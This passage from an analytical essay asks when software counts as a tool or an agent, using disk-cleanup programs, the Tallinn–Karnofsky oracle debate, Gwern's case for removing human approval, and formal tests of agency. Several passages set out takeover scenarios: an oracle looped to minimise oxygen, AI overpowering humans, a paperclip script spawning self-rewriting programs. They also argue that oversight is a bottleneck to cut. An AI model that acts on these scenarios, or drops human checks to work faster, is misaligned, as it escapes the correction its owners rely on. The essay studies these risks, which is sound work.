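Neither program meets the definition by itself, but the two together do if a built-in rule counts as an agenda. The owner can then make an agent out of two non-agents by adding a line to a crontab. This is consistent with Franklin and Graesser's statement that an agent's subroutines need not be agents.

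They would probably have accepted Version 2, because one of their examples of an agent is very similar. Sumpy is a program that moves around a Unix file system, compressing files and making backups, and goes to sleep when the computer is busy. It is more responsive than Version 2, which runs at 2:30 however busy the computer is. But they also regard each of Sumpy's parts as an agent, including the part that only compresses files.

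Franklin and Graesser asked whether a looser definition from IBM would cover a payroll program that "called itself on a certain day of the month". A line in a crontab would have almost the same effect. Scheduling the program would make it run over time, but its payslips would still not affect what it senses later, which Franklin and Graesser's own definition also requires. Running unattended is therefore not enough to make a program an agent by their definition, though a payroll program that stores each employee's tax total and reads it back the following month is harder to exclude.

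The requirement about an agenda is the least clear. Franklin and Graesser also list properties that agents can have, where they explain "goal-oriented" as not simply acting in response to the environment. They say everything that meets their definition of an agent has this property. A thermostat doesn't seem to have it, because it only responds to the temperature, and Version 2 only responds to dates. Both are agents if a built-in rule is enough for an agenda. But if an agenda requires more than responding to the environment, the paper is wrong to count a thermostat as an agent, and Version 2 isn't one either.

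Franklin and Graesser expected their definition to fail in borderline cases. They also thought it was too broad to be useful on its own, so they proposed adding requirements such as planning or learning from experience, neither of which Version 2 does.

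## How a tool becomes an agent when it is put in a loop, and why people do it

A system that only answers questions can become part of an agent without any change to its own code. Tallinn raised this in May 2011, in emails with Karnofsky after their phone call. He imagined an oracle that could answer nearly any question but had no drive to act. He called it unstable, because somebody only had to connect it to a trivial "master" program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that keeps asking the oracle which data packets to send to the internet in order to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. The oracle only answers, but if the master program sends the packets, the two together pursue a goal. Tallinn thought somebody might connect them on purpose or through a bug.

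Karnofsky replied that Google Maps doesn't drive anyone's car unless the owner hooks the car up to it, which he thought was "neither easy nor tempting". Tallinn then asked whether adding such a loop would be rather trivial, and Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely." He was unsure because a program that can only send packets of data might achieve less than an able-bodied person with plenty of money. The usual answer is that humans worked out how to kill elephants, and a cleverer system would work out how to overpower humans. Karnofsky thought this was probably correct.

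His reservation also applies to humbler systems. A master program without permission to delete files can't clear a disk, however good its oracle is.

### Three passes through the loop

Version 4, the language model that keeps 20% of the disk free without asking, needs only a few lines around the model:

```
history = [instruction]
repeat:
    action = model(history)
    if action is "finished": stop
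    result = run(action)
    add action and result to history
```

Karnofsky's Google Maps program had a loop too, but it went through predictions and changed nothing outside the program. This loop runs a command, and the next call to the model includes what happened. For the 500-gigabyte disk, three passes might go like this:

| Pass | What is new in the history | Command from the model | Result |
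|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The instruction to keep 20% free | Measure the free space and the largest folders | 60 GB free; the cache holds 15 GB and the recordings 90 GB |
| 2 | The measurements | Empty the cache | 75 GB free |
| 3 | The new total | Compress some of the recordings | 100 GB free |

On the fourth call, the model returns "finished" and the loop stops. If emptying the cache had freed only 11 gigabytes because a browser was using part of it, the third call would have included that fact, and the model could have compressed a few more recordings. Version 3 needs one extra line before `run` that asks the owner for permission and records any refusal in the history.

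On every pass, the model produces the next command to run. The owner could replace the loop by pasting the history into a chat window, copying out each command and running it by hand. Most people would then say that the model was giving advice.

### What present agents are made of

Commercial agents are built the same way. The industry calls the software around the model a *harness*, and Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses the word for the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the code that manages what the model reads. The model can't see earlier turns by itself, so the harness resends the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions each time it calls the model.

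An agent can act through very simple software. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, with only a command line and a text editor. That was the best result at the time.

Long tasks also need memory, because the history eventually becomes longer than a model can take in at once. One solution is to give the model a folder where it can save notes. How much this helps depends on the model, as Anthropic found when it had several of them play Pokémon. After 14,000 steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had got no further than the second town, and two of its 31 files of notes were near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had ten files, including a list of lessons from its failures, and had won three gym badges.

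A competent agent therefore needs more than a simple loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes much of current agents' ability to *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Developers reward models for completing tasks whose results a program can check, and the models get better at making plans and using tools. The master program is as trivial as Tallinn expected, but in his scenario somebody plugs in an oracle that had no preparation for acting, whereas developers now prepare models to work inside such a program.

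### Workflows and agents

Some programs call a language model many times without being agents in the industry's sense. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, December 2024) distinguishes *workflows* from agents. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence of steps in code and the model does its part of each one, whereas in an agent the model decides which steps to take and which tools to use. Anthropic calls both "agentic systems", which is a little confusing.

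A workflow for the full disk might run every night and do the following:

1. List the files in the downloads folder that are more than 30 days old.
2. Ask a model to label each file replaceable or irreplaceable.
3. Delete the replaceable ones.
4. Ask the model to write a summary, and email it to the owner.

This program might well have kept the photographs from 2019 that the nightly script deleted. The model's labels determine which files are kept, but the model can't look in another folder or skip the deletions because the disk is nearly empty. The difference between a workflow and an agent is whether the model chooses the steps, not whether a person supervises it. This program is therefore a workflow, even though it runs unattended like Version 4. Version 3 can be an agent even though it asks before every command, since Anthropic's agents may pause for human feedback.

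Workflows and agents seem to differ in degree, by how many decisions the programmers leave to the model, so the boundary is less sharp than the definitions suggest. In one of Anthropic's workflows, one call to a model writes a draft and another criticises it, in a loop, but the code fixes what each call does. In another, a model divides a job into subtasks that no programmer listed in advance and hands them to other calls. Anthropic still classes this as a workflow, though the model has decided most of what will happen.

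Anthropic's later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, repeats these terms and the contrast between them. In August 2025 Willison was still avoiding the word "agent" as "infuriatingly vague", but by September he was using it, without defining it, to mean a language model that calls tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, from August 2026, also distinguishes agents from workflows by their loop of planning, acting and observing. It adds that chess engines and rule-based automation have such loops too, so this test would count as agents some programs that Anthropic's definition excludes.

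### Which part is the agent?

Suppose Version 4 uses a calculator program to work out how much more space it needs. The calculator subtracts 60 from 100 and returns 40, whether the next command will empty a cache or wipe the disk. The calculator is clearly a tool, and it remains one inside an agent.

The language model is arguably in the same position, since each call turns one piece of text into another and then ends. Ruffini and Castaldo (2026), in *From the Sorcerer's Apprentice to Crystal Nights*, hold that a language model by itself is not an agent, and that agency belongs to the whole loop, including the memory, the means of acting and the objective. But a model does far more of the choosing than a calculator does. The same files survive if the owner swaps one calculator for another, while Version 4 may behave quite differently with another model, as the Pokémon players did.

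The loop is easier to replace. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service, introduced in 2026, that splits an agent into a log of everything that has happened, a harness, and a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where the model can run code and edit files. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the model gets an error message and can request a new sandbox. So an agent could finish a job with a different harness and sandbox from the ones it started with. Anthropic calls the model and harness the "brain", and the sandboxes and tools the "hands".

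Separating the model from its tools suits engineers who want to replace parts. For someone worried about their files, it makes more sense to treat the whole loop as the agent, because a model can't delete anything without tools, and the same model can delete more if it has broader permissions.

The boundary of an agent can also be drawn too widely. In a footnote, Gwern wonders whether Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, is a "secret agent". Google presumably tests variations of the app on its users and keeps the ones that increase use and advertising revenue, while drivers' phones report how the traffic responds. Together, the app, the company and the drivers form a loop that tries things and adjusts. But people at Google would choose what those tests reward, so the agent seems to be the business. The software that displays a route still works as the tool Karnofsky described.

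A tool can become more of an agent without gaining any new way to act, as YouTube's recommender seems to show. According to Gwern, its developers first used a system that predicted which video a person would watch next, then replaced it with one that used reinforcement learning. The new system's lead author said in 2019 that it accounts for the later effects of each recommendation and can "lead the users toward a different state". He called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. Both systems only recommend videos, but the second chooses them for their effect on the viewer, like the persuader that Karnofsky's critics worried about.

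### An oracle that recommends a loop

Tallinn expected a person or a bug to supply the master program. In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, which Veedrac posted on LessWrong in 2022, the oracle writes one itself. The story concerns a language model with no wants, no memory between calls, and no ability to think coherently for more than the equivalent of about ten seconds. A user asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short script, which in simplified form looks like this:

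```
ideas = model("List ways to get the most paperclips by tomorrow")
for each idea in ideas:
    code = model("Write code that carries out this idea: " + idea)
    run(code)
```

The model was trained to give good answers, and running many ideas at once is a good answer to the question, so nothing in the story requires the model to have a hidden wish to become an agent.

The user reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what could have happened if the user had run it. The script might have crashed, or placed a dozen orders for paperclips. But one of the calls might also have produced code to track the remaining time and rewrite the original script, and later calls might have improved on that code. The result would have been a mass of programs pursuing paperclips, built around a model no cleverer than before. Veedrac concludes, "The agent doesn't have to be the smart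 piece of the system."

This story is fiction, and as Veedrac admits, the disastrous version happens only if a lot of untested code works. By Anthropic's definition, the script is a workflow, because its steps are fixed and no results come back to the model, although it might write an agent. The story does show that an honest answer to an innocent question can be a program that acts. Under Karnofsky's definition, a person has to notice this and decide whether to run the program.

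The script itself no longer seems unusual. Coding agents routinely run commands that a model wrote, and Anthropic lets its models start *subagents*, which are other instances of the model that work on part of a task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, subagents improved Claude Opus 4.6's results by 2.8% over its best runs without them.

### The economic reason for removing the human

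Gwern gives two reasons why people will turn tools into agents. The economic one rests on Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one step of a process can't save more time than that step took. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the program's speed.

The effect gets stronger as models improve. Suppose that in Version 3 the model takes five seconds to produce and run a command, and the owner takes five seconds to approve it:

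| | Model's time | Owner's time | Total per command | Speed-up from removing the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5 s | 5 s | 10 s | 2 times |
| Model ten times faster | 0.5 s | 5 s | 5.5 s | 11 times |

The owner takes as long as before, but that is now 91% of the total time. Tallinn anticipated this in 2011, when he suggested that competing groups would be under pressure to reduce the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but didn't think it was very relevant, because the first group to switch on such a system would probably already have won.

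For an overnight chore, the five seconds matter less than the fact that somebody has to be awake. If Version 3 asks for permission at 2:31 a.m. and the owner gets up at 7:00, it waits almost four and a half hours.

People can also make the results worse. Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the software to check for blunders. Later, players let the software propose moves and picked among them. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The human contribution shrank to preparing openings.

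Other pressures work against turning tools into agents. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change, and lists as further reading Eric Drexler's 2019 argument that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency. Anthropic, which sells agents, advises developers to use the simplest system that works, since agents cost more and their errors can compound. Removing human approval also doesn't always speed up the work, because a person isn't always the slowest step. At Anthropic, the number of code changes that developers merged each day grew more than tenfold, and the biggest bottleneck turned out to be the version control system that stores and combines them.

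### Why choosing actions helps a system learn

The other reason is that a system that chooses its actions can learn more from less data. Suppose someone wants to know how far they can compress a recording before viewers notice, and there are 1,000 compression settings. A system that chooses each test can start in the middle and halve the range every time, so it finds the cut-off in about ten tests. If it learns from settings picked at random, it needs on average about two-thirds of them before it has tried the two on either side of the cut-off.

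Gwern extends this argument to almost every part of an AI system. A model can choose which parts of its input to focus on, how long to compute, and which examples to learn from. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, because it could then explore positions that had never come up in those games.

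Recent evidence gives this some support. When Anthropic let Claude Opus 4.6 write code to filter the output of its tools, instead of reading everything they returned, its accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. However, both versions were agents, one with more choices than the other, so the result doesn't show how an agent compares with a tool.

Gwern's argument also uses "action" very broadly. Choosing which part of an image to examine is an action in Gwern's sense, but it changes nothing outside the computer, and Karnofsky's tool could do it too. AlphaGo practised by making millions of moves, but its developers could still have had it display its best move for a person to play. Gwern answers that there is no firm line between an algorithm and its environment, only layers that the algorithm may or may not control. That is fair, but programmers can still decide which layers it controls.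 The argument counts against Karnofsky's tool, which has a fixed data set, mainly when a system would have to act in the world to get the data it needs, for example by running an experiment.

### Can an agent always match a tool?

Gwern also gives a proof, described in the essay as trivial, that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always match a tool by choosing not to act and just reporting, and it can do better where acting helps.

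This is true of the best possible agent, for the same reason that the best dish on a long menu is at least as good as the best dish on the first page. Finding that agent can be difficult. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and that it runs long enough to make up for what it loses by experimenting. The second assumption may not hold for an agent that manages someone's disk. If Version 4 learns to leave old photographs alone by deleting some, it may never make up for the loss.

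The proof also holds only if declining uses no resources. Version 1 lists old files with one line of code, using almost no resources. Version 4 could produce the same list, but only after several calls to a language model to decide that a list was the best response. The proof also requires the agent to have the right goal. If its instruction mentions only free space, deleting the photographs counts as a success, and the agent has no reason to decline.

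Even an agent that always declines when it should gives its owner less assurance than version 1 does. The owner knows that version 1 can't delete a file, and doesn't have to trust its judgement.

### What people expected in 2012 and what they built

In the part of his essay reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky wrote that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", since practically all existing software worked that way. In the emails, he said he expected that people would not connect software to something that acts until they were very confident it was safe. He also thought developers were unlikely to give an AGI an open-ended task with full authority to intervene in the world.

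Some of this turned out well. The first widely useful general systems were language models, which take in text and return text. His claim that programmers can separate calculation from execution is also true of Claude Code, where the model and the code that runs its commands are different pieces of software. A setting controls whether a person has to approve the commands before they run.

The expectation of restraint proved much less accurate. Connecting a model to the world was easy, and many reasonable people were tempted to do it. By January 2026, according to Ruffini and Castaldo, anyone could install OpenClaw, a program that keeps a language model running on the user's own computer with access to email, calendars and files. By August, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* reported that organisations were using agents to process documents, answer customers and write production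 code. The same report describes the governance of even a single agent as an unsolved problem, so these organisations were not waiting until they were very confident. Karnofsky was talking about AGI, however, and a company may need less confidence to let an agent answer questions about deliveries.

Karnofsky also misjudged how developers would build a general system. Besides expecting them to copy the way humans make predictions, he thought in 2011 that learning by trial and error suited games like chess, and that a general system could learn that way only with a perfect simulation of the whole world. Developers instead trained models on enormous amounts of text, and then by trial and error on tasks with checkable results. He was partly right about the limits of trial and error. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds that agents do best in software, where a program can quickly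 detect mistakes, and struggle most in fields such as law, where checking takes an expert.

Gwern was right about the economic pressure. The prediction about intelligence is harder to judge, because models that had only learned to predict text became very capable before anyone made good agents out of them. Gwern had thought the idea of agent-like behaviour arising inside a tool was mostly theoretical, until GPT-3, a 2020 language model trained only to predict text, proved able to imitate agents. Reinforcement learning then became important for turning such models into competent agents, which fits Gwern's argument better.

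Karnofsky became much more worried about AI. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, an essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons for their lack of concern, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. He changed his mind about the experts after getting to know the field, but he could have done so while still thinking the distinction was sound.

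Tallinn was right that the master program would be trivial, and right to suspect that AI developers would use their own systems as programmers, as Anthropic now does with Claude Code. His warning of disaster is still untested, because nobody has yet connected a master program to the kind of system he and Karnofsky had agreed to discuss by the end of the emails, one better than the best human teams at every intellectual task.

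## Tests that look at how a system chooses and whose goals it serves

Karnofsky's definition leaves a lot of ordinary software unclassified. Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer moves data around its memory without anyone's approval, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without suggesting the change to the driver. Like the nightly script, such software doesn't report results to a person or need to calculate which action would be best.

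A commenter on Yudkowsky's reply proposed defining an agent as a system that models the world and selects actions depending on what its model predicts will happen if it selects them. A tool may also contain a model, and may even act on it, but it doesn't select actions this way. The definition doesn't depend on whether a person sees the action first. The commenter thought it picked out the systems most likely to become dangerous if they became more powerful.

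The commenter used self-driving cars as an example. A car that brakes whenever it detects a certain kind of object at a certain distance is a tool, because it follows a narrow rule. A more advanced car might have to decide in a split second whether an unusual emergency manoeuvre would avoid a collision, which would make it more like an agent.

By this definition, Version 2 is a tool because the script deletes files without predicting how much space that will free or what the owner will lose. Google Maps is also a tool, because it predicts what will happen if the driver takes a route, not what will happen if it displays one. The persuader is an agent because it picks its messages for their effect on the reader.

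Versions 3 and 4 are harder to classify than they look. When the language model produces a command to empty the cache, it may have predicted that this will free 15 gigabytes, or it may only have learned that people who write about full disks usually recommend emptying the cache. The command is the same either way, and the owner can't tell which happened by reading the loop's code.

### Dennett's intentional stance

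A test of behaviour avoids this problem. In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three strategies for predicting what something will do. The *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. The *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery.

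An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, then predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett holds that any system whose behavior can be predicted this way, reliably and in detail, really does have beliefs and goals, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

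The owner of the full disk could use the intentional stance to predict what Version 4 will do. Nobody can predict its next command by inspecting the billions of numbers in a language model, but the owner knows that it was told to keep 20% of the disk free and that it has just measured 60 gigabytes of free space and a 15-gigabyte cache. The owner can therefore predict that it will look for things it can safely remove and stop when about 100 gigabytes are free, even if they can't predict the exact commands. Dennett makes the same point about chess, where the stance often can't single out one move but can narrow many legal moves to about half a dozen.

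Dennett requires that attributing beliefs and desires to something give us predictive power that we didn't already have. Without this condition, the intentional stance would work on everything. His example is a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. These attributions correctly predict that the lectern will stay put, but he excludes it because we could already predict that without them.

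Version 1 fails for the same reason, since we can already predict exactly what it will do from its command. Version 2 also fails, because if we ascribe to it its owner's goal of keeping the disk from filling up, we get wrong predictions, since the script doesn't check how full the disk is. Ascribing the goal of having no downloads older than 30 days does give correct predictions, but that goal only restates the command.

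Dennett counts the thermostat as an intentional system of the lowest kind. Half jokingly, he grants it about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or the boiler is on. Even this is generous, because the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank without any internal change.

Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to move the device to another job without its detecting the change, and more reasonable to say that its beliefs are about heat and this room. Dennett finds "no magic moment" in this progression when real beliefs begin, so having beliefs is a matter of degree under his test.

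*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues for a stricter condition. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical mechanism covers exactly those cases. Only the goal unites them, so mentioning the goal explains something. A thermostat fails this condition because one mechanism covers everything it does, and Version 2 fails for the same reason. Version 4 passes because measuring folders, emptying a cache and compressing recordings have little in common except their purpose.

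*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* reaches a similar conclusion about language models in general. It classes them as agent-like based on their behaviour, partly because they can use feedback to change their approach to a task, which standard software can't do.

One could still object that usefulness depends on the observer. An engineer does not need to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. Robert Nozick suggested that vastly intelligent Martians might not need to ascribe them to humans either, because they could predict every human movement from physics. Dennett replied that these Martians would miss something real. They might foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, but fail to see that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. He concluded that anyone is free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it succeeds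 is an objective fact.

### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It describes a device by a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal that it tries to achieve. A thermostat can be described as a device that starts heating when the temperature is below the target, or as an agent that tries to keep the temperature near the target. The two descriptions are about equally simple, so the thermostat is a borderline case.

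They contrast it with the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves, which can play Go well without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device takes a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas describing it as an agent only requires saying that its goal is to win at Go. If the network turned out to predict nothing, the commenter's definition might make it a tool, but Orseau and colleagues' test would still strongly favour calling it an agent.

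Their calculation starts by giving the two explanations equal odds, then applies Bayes' rule to what the system does:

```
P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G = sum over possible goals of:    (weight of goal)   × P(behaviour | goal)
D = sum over possible devices of:  (weight of device) × P(behaviour | device)
```

G is the probability of the behaviour if the system is some kind of agent, and D is its probability if the system is some kind of device. The weights express how plausible each goal or device was beforehand, and each set of weights adds up to 1.

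Consider a thermostat as an example, with invented numbers. It faces two situations, too cold and too warm, and can heat or not heat in each, which allows four possible devices. Suppose there are also four possible goals: to keep the room near the target temperature, far from it, as hot as possible or as cold as possible. One of the four devices and one of the four goals fit a normal thermostat, so if all the weights are equal, D and G are both 1/4 and the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.5.

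Suppose the disk can have plenty of space, slightly too little or far too little. In each situation, a program can do nothing, delete old downloads, empty the cache or compress recordings, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible devices. There are also four possible goals, one of which is to keep 20% of the disk free with as little disruption as possible. Version 4 does nothing in the first situation, empties the cache in the second and compresses recordings in the third. This behavior fits that goal and one of the 64 devices. Version 2 deletes old downloads every time, which fits one device and none of the goals.

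| Program | D | G | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| Version 4 | 1/64 | 1/4 | 0.94 |
| Version 2 | 1/64 | 0 | 0 |
| Version 2, if "have no old downloads" is a fifth possible goal | 1/64 | 1/5 | 0.93 |

Version 4 scores highly because one goal explains three different choices, while a device needs a separate entry for each. The last row shows a weakness of the test, since the observer can make the script score as a probable agent by adding one more goal to the list.

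One problem is that the example gives a very simple device the same weight as a complicated one. The most general form of Orseau and colleagues' theory gives more weight to devices with shorter descriptions, and "Always delete old downloads" is very short. If it had a weight of 1/8, the probability in the last row would fall to 0.62.

Orseau and colleagues used a simulated grid with walls and four coloured balloons to try a version that allows for mistakes. A triangle moves around the grid. A device would react only to its last move and what is in the next cell, while an agent would be trying to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by hundreds of millions to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by about 900 to one. It also favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps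 to reach a balloon only 36 steps away.

In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for a different one. The triangle counted as a device if agents had to stick to one goal, and as an agent if they could switch goals. The probabilities are exact, but they depend on which goals and devices the observer thought to include.

### What the system would do in a different world

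A calculation based only on behaviour can also count an accident as a choice. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock acts like something that wants to stop the water, but it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way.

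Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and slides the other way otherwise. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right and a 10% chance that it is on the left. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. An experimenter can then change the ice or the cheese:

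| World | Chance of cheese by going right | Chance of cheese by going left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| The cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The mouse passes the first part of the test if it switches to going left after either change. It first needs a chance to discover the change, for example through repeated trials, because even a perfectly rational mouse can't respond to a change it doesn't know about.

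The second part tests why the mouse switched. Suppose the experimenter puts the mouse in a random square whichever way it goes, so that its choice makes no difference. A mouse that was choosing to get the cheese would then have no reason to respond to where the cheese usually is. If its choices still changed with the position of the cheese, something other than their consequences would have to explain the change.

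A similar experiment identifies the mouse's goal. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets any cheese, it stops adjusting its behavior to how slippery the ice is. This shows that it wanted to be in a particular square only to get the cheese. Kenton and colleagues give an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. They prove that its answers are correct under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally.

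The same test applies to the disk programs. Suppose deleted files now go to a trash folder on the same disk, where they take up as much space as before. Version 2 keeps deleting old downloads every night, although this no longer frees space. If Version 4 deletes a file, it can detect at the next measurement that this freed no space, and then empty the trash or try something else. If the owner explained the change in the instruction, Version 4 could take it into account from the start.

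Version 3 would adapt in the same way, because its owner's approval is part of how its actions influence the world. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which a person may override a system's decisions. The system is still an agent, and its best policy generally depends on how the person overrides it. If the owner refuses every command that compresses recordings, Version 3 does better by proposing something else.

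A system that only makes recommendations can also be an agent by this test. Some researchers had proposed a safer recommender that would score its suggestions by a model's predictions of what a user will click, instead of the user's real clicks. They expected this to remove any incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from records of past clicks. If people began to react differently to what they saw, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The system would then still be adapting to the way it influences people.

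Under this test, a thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in cold weather. But the thermostat and its design process together are an agent, because the designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. Likewise, Version 2 isn't an agent by itself, but it is one together with an owner who would notice the problem and edit the crontab.

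They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally isn't, because it no longer changes. Version 4 is harder to classify. Its language model doesn't change during the job either, but its commands do change when the history contains new information. An observer could call this adaptation, or say that the model has one fixed policy that covers every possible history.

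*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition for AI systems under the name "functional agency", which concerns what a system does and not whether it has experiences. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues' algorithm can find an agent in one causal model and none in another that is essentially the same, because only the first includes separate variables for the mechanisms. It also argues for a continuous measure based on how well a goal predicts behaviour, rather than a yes-or-no answer.

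### The four programs compared

| | Chooses by predicting results | Intentional stance | Agent or device | Would adapt to a changed world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Version 1**: lists old files | No | No: adds nothing to the command | Device | No |
| **Version 2**: deletes old files nightly | No | No: the owner's goal predicts wrongly | Device, unless the list of goals includes "have no old downloads" | Not alone, but yes together with its owner |
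| **Version 3**: language model, asks first | Probably, but hard to verify | Yes | Agent | Yes, if responding to the history counts |
| **Version 4**: language model, doesn't ask | Probably, but hard to verify | Yes | Agent | Yes, if responding to the history counts |
| **Thermostat** | No | Barely | Even odds | Not alone, but yes together with its designers |

Versions 3 and 4 get the same result in every column, because removing the approval step doesn't change how the model chooses. Franklin and Graesser's definition, by contrast, can count a thermostat and Version 2 as full agents. The results for the simplest systems in these tests depend most on the observer's choices, such as which goals to list or whether to include the designer.

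### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every test of agency depends on such choices. They start from a common account on which an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these without first making a commitment that the system itself doesn't settle. A *frame* is a set of four such commitments:

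- **What is inside the system.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or of the surroundings, depending on the activity. The boundary of Version 2 could go around the `find` command, around the command and cron, or around both and the owner.
- **Which causes to consider.** When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the ball and its operator seem to be the source of the action. When a bird flaps its wings, the bird does. An observer has to choose a set of possible causes before they can identify the source.
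- **What counts as a real goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock can have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, a goal that gives every outcome a score of zero is consistent with any behaviour at all. Some further principle has to exclude such goals.
- **What counts as adapting.** A rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts. It isn't adaptive if the same input always leads to the same output and only a change in the rule itself counts. This is the difficulty about the frozen language model in Version 4.

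The argument applies to all three developed tests. Kenton and colleagues accept it, and write that a different choice of variables can change which parts of a model are decisions. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's intentional stance could become a principle for choosing frames, by favouring the frame that predicts or explains the most.

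An answer that depends on a frame can still be right or wrong within that frame. Speed depends on a frame too, but two people who measure a train's speed relative to the ground should get the same number. Likewise, two people who agree to leave the owner out should agree that Version 2 doesn't adapt when deletion stops freeing space. However, Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary and leave open which principles for choosing one are defensible. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not yet formally defined a frame or given a proof.

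The purpose of a practical question often suggests what to count as part of the system. Someone who wants to know whether the script will notice a problem at 2:30 in the morning should leave out the owner, who is asleep. But the owner should be included if the question is whether the script will still be doing the wrong thing next year, because they might correct it before then.

### Whose goals the system serves

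Another test for distinguishing tools from agents is where their goals come from. On this view, an agent pursues its own goals, while a tool pursues goals someone else gave it, whether or not anyone supervises it.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) makes a strong version of this argument. Rehak holds that agency requires an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. AI systems get their purposes from outside. Output that seems spontaneous, such as a chatbot's, seems so because developers deliberately built in some randomness. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer or operator modifies it, as people do with tools. By this criterion, all four disk programs are tools, including Version 4.

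Rehak applies the same reasoning to autonomy. People set a self-driving car's goals and rules, and the car then pursues those goals flexibly, so Rehak would rather call it automated than autonomous. Rehak is concerned about accountability, because people who describe software as an independent agent may overlook the company or public authority that bought it and uses it for its own purposes.

The usual objection is that human employees also pursue goals set by others. An accountant who prepares a client's tax return did not choose the goal and has a manager who corrects mistakes, but is clearly an agent. In law and economics, "agent" normally means someone who acts on another's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses a quoted phrase to describe agency as an "ancient device for getting business done", and notes that computer scientists define it differently.

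A defender of the criterion can reply that accountants also have their own goals. They took the job for the salary, they can resign, and they may refuse to falsify a return, whereas Version 4 has no goals beyond its work on the disk. This is a good reply, but it changes the criterion so that an agent can spend all day on other people's goals as long as it also has some of its own.

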